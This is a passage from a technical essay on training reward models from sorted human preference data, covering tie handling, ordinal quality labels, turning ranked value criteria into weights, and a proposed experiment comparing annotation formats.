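| B beats D | 73.1% | 74.9% | 72.1% |

Leaving out pairs that share a column overstates the differences between responses. Two responses share the middle column only when an annotator ranks them next to each other, which is when the worse response is most likely to be ahead. Counting such a pair as half a win for each response understates the differences, because the better response would still be ahead in 59% to 73% of the hidden orders. Summing over the possible orders avoids both errors here because it uses the actual probability of each sort. The errors are small, so leaving out these pairs is acceptable if a team wants to keep the ordinary pairwise loss.

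Liu and colleagues tested half-win labels with two small reward models and 32,768 training pairs. They varied the share of ties from none to all:

| Share of ties | RewardBench accuracy, Llama-3.2-1B | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Moderate shares of ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench, but they raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points on pairs from the same source as the training data. A reward model trained only on ties can minimise its loss by giving every response the same score, so it learns nothing useful.

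These results support using genuine ties. Liu and colleagues assume that labels are correct on average, so that if 80% of people prefer one response, the average label for the pair is 0.8. They ensured this by generating the labels with a larger reward model. For such a pair, the program would record a win 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time. Ties produced by quotas are not correct on average, as the last column of the earlier table shows.

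Statisticians have also built ties into the ranking model. The software described in *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) estimates how common ties of each size are, along with the items' scores. Henderson (2022), in *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties*, assumes that each item receives a random whole number and items tie when their numbers match. Both approaches suit free sorts, where the number of ties reflects how similar the items seem. A forced sort with quotas of 1, 2 and 1 always produces exactly one tie, so an estimate of how common ties are would reflect the quotas rather than the annotator's judgments.

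To separate the two kinds of tie, the interface could let the annotator mark, after the sort, any responses in the same column that she considers about equal. The team would use half-win labels for those and treat the order of the rest as unknown. This step would also have been useful for *ImageReward*, where the limit on each slot sometimes forced annotators to tie images.

### Adding labels for absolute quality

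None of these methods teaches a reward model whether the best response is any good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a model that can learn this as well as the order. It gives each response a probability for every whole-number score from 1 to 9, rather than a single score. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a score drawn from its probabilities is higher than one drawn from the other's. If response A has a 50% chance of scoring 6 and a 50% chance of scoring 8, and response B is certain to score 7, A wins half the time.

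Some training pairs also have a label of good, normal or bad for each response. Training then steers good responses towards scores of 7 to 9, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and bad ones towards 1 to 3. In a strict version of this method, nothing pushes a good response and a bad one further apart once both scores are in their ranges. Chen and colleagues therefore widened the permitted combinations of scores so that a bigger gap still reduced the loss. Without this change, accuracy on a test of verifiable answers fell by 1.0 to 2.9 points.

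With the probabilities alone, the new loss beat an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 points on four benchmarks when both started from the same 32-billion-parameter model. Adding quality labels changed the average over those benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on the size of the model. Chen and colleagues attribute these mixed results to the labels for general topics, which came mostly from an AI model with light human correction. On role-play conversations, which people had labelled in more detail, the labels raised a smaller model's accuracy from 74.4% to 75.8%. They also made the scores easier to interpret, because good and bad responses ended up in different parts of the scale.

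For sorted data, the quality labels could come from the line that an annotator draws between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Responses above the line would get one label and those below it another, while the sort would supply the order. The labels must not come from the columns, because a top column contains the best response in the set, which may still be bad. Chen and colleagues' method also accepts pairs without quality labels, so annotators would need to draw the line for only some of the prompts.

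### From sorted values to weights

A team can connect sorted value statements to responses in three steps:

1. Rewrite each value as a criterion that someone can check in a response, such as "is honest about the novel's faults".
2. Have people or a language model check which criteria each response meets.
3. Give each criterion a weight that reflects its place in the sort, and add up the weights of the criteria that the response meets.

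The total can serve as the reward itself, or the team can use it to decide which response wins each training pair.

Column numbers are even less suitable as weights than as targets. In the 140-statement grid, they would give 56 statements a negative weight, so a response would lose points for respecting values that the person may well hold. Weights should be positive unless the person has marked a value as rejected.

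Even positive weights in the right order leave a lot open. Decision analysts have several formulas for turning a ranking into weights. Rank-sum weights fall in equal steps, so four criteria get 4, 3, 2 and 1 parts out of ten. Rank-order-centroid weights are the average of all the possible sets of weights that follow the ranking and add up to 1. With m criteria, the weight for rank k is:

weight = (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/m) / m

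Suppose someone ranks four criteria for advice about a friend's bad novel:

| Criterion | Rank-order-centroid weight | Rank-sum weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Honest about the faults | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| 2. Kind to the friend | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 3. Provides a message to send | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 4. Short | 0.06 | 0.1 |

One response lists every fault at length and meets only the first criterion. Another is a long, warm message, ready to send, that hides the faults but meets the second and third criteria. The honest list scores higher with rank-order-centroid weights (0.52 to 0.42), but the misleading message scores higher with rank-sum weights (0.5 to 0.4). Both sets of weights follow the person's ranking of the criteria, yet they would train the model to behave in opposite ways.

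Sorting the criteria into columns instead of fully ranking them doesn't help. With column quotas of 1, 2 and 1, the team could give the two middle criteria the average of their weights, but each pair of totals would stay the same.

Yamashita and colleagues point out that using any weighted sum means deciding how far a gain on one requirement makes up for a loss on another. They instead leave pairs that involve such a trade-off unordered. A team with sorted values can do the same but leave fewer pairs unordered, because it knows which criteria matter more.

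The check counts how many criteria each response meets among the top one, top two, top three and all four. If one response is never behind on these counts and is ahead at least once, it wins under any positive weights that give higher-ranked criteria more weight. The honest list has counts of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the warm message has 0, 1, 2 and 2. The list is ahead on the first count and the message is ahead on the last two, so the ranking doesn't determine which one wins.

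A response can meet or miss four criteria in 16 ways, which form 120 pairs. Without a ranking of the criteria, a response is certain to win only if it meets every criterion the other meets and at least one more, which settles 65 pairs. The ranking raises that to 110. Of the remaining ten, the two formulas pick opposite winners in three and the same winner in two, while rank-sum weights produce a tie in the other five. These ten pairs matter more than their number suggests if real responses often involve the same trade-offs. The share of pairs left open also grows with the number of criteria, from one in 28 with three criteria to ten in 120 with four.

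The remaining decisions should go to people, not to a formula. The team can show annotators pairs of responses that the ranking leaves open and ask which they prefer. It can then fit the weights with a version of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum of weight × (criterion met by X − criterion met by Y)))

Each "criterion met" is 1 or 0, and the fit keeps the weights positive and in ranked order. If annotators regularly prefer the honest list to the warm message, the first weight must be larger than the second and third combined. Asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response could also show how large the difference is.

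The team should check whether people make the same trade-offs on other kinds of prompts, because weights that fit advice about a novel may not fit medical advice, where honesty probably deserves more weight. It should also avoid averaging weights across groups with opposing priorities. If half the people put honesty first and half put kindness first, the average would treat the two as equal, which neither half wants. Using separate weights for each shared viewpoint would keep that disagreement visible.

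### Testing the formats against each other

A fair test would randomly assign annotators to four groups and give each group the same number of paid hours, for example 40 people for five hours each. Every group would work through the same shuffled list of prompts, with the same four responses to each, until the time ran out.

One group would rate each response from 1 to 7. A second would judge two separate pairs per prompt, so that they also read each response once, and could answer "equal". A third would sort the responses into three ordered categories without quotas, and a fourth would do the same with quotas of 1, 2 and 1. Four 300-word responses take about five minutes to read, so a group can cover at most 2,400 prompts in 200 hours:

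| Format | Ordered pairs per prompt | Maximum in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0 to 6 | 14,400 |
| Pairwise choices | 0 to 2 | 4,800 |
| Free sort | 0 to 5 | 12,000 |
| Forced sort | 5 | 12,000 |

The real numbers would be lower because annotators also need time to decide. If forced sorts take longer, the forced-sort group will cover fewer prompts, which should count against the format.

The team would then train reward models from the same starting model, with several runs for each format. It should use more than one loss where the format allows it, because a poor choice of loss could make a good format look bad. Sorts would use the pairwise and Plackett-Luce losses, and ratings would use direct prediction and a pairwise loss.

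Reward models tend to do better when they are tested in the format they were trained on, so the final test should use none of the four formats. One option is to have each reward model pick the best of 16 new responses to a new prompt, then have people who took no part in the training edit the pick until they would be willing to send it. The editors don't know which reward model chose it. The better reward model is the one whose picks need fewer changes. Some editors may leave a long answer alone because editing it is tedious, so the team should plant a few obvious errors to check that they are reading carefully.

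Only prompts for which two reward models pick different responses help to show which model is better. If one model's picks need less editing on 55% of those prompts, the team would need about 780 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing all four formats with one another would take more prompts.

The free-sort group isolates the effect of the quotas. If forced sorts beat pairwise choices but only match free sorts, the advantage comes from seeing all four responses together, and the team can drop the quotas. If forced sorts also beat free sorts, the quotas are helping. The team should also compare forced and free sorts separately on prompts whose responses differ clearly and on prompts whose responses are nearly equal, since quotas are most likely to add noise in the second group.
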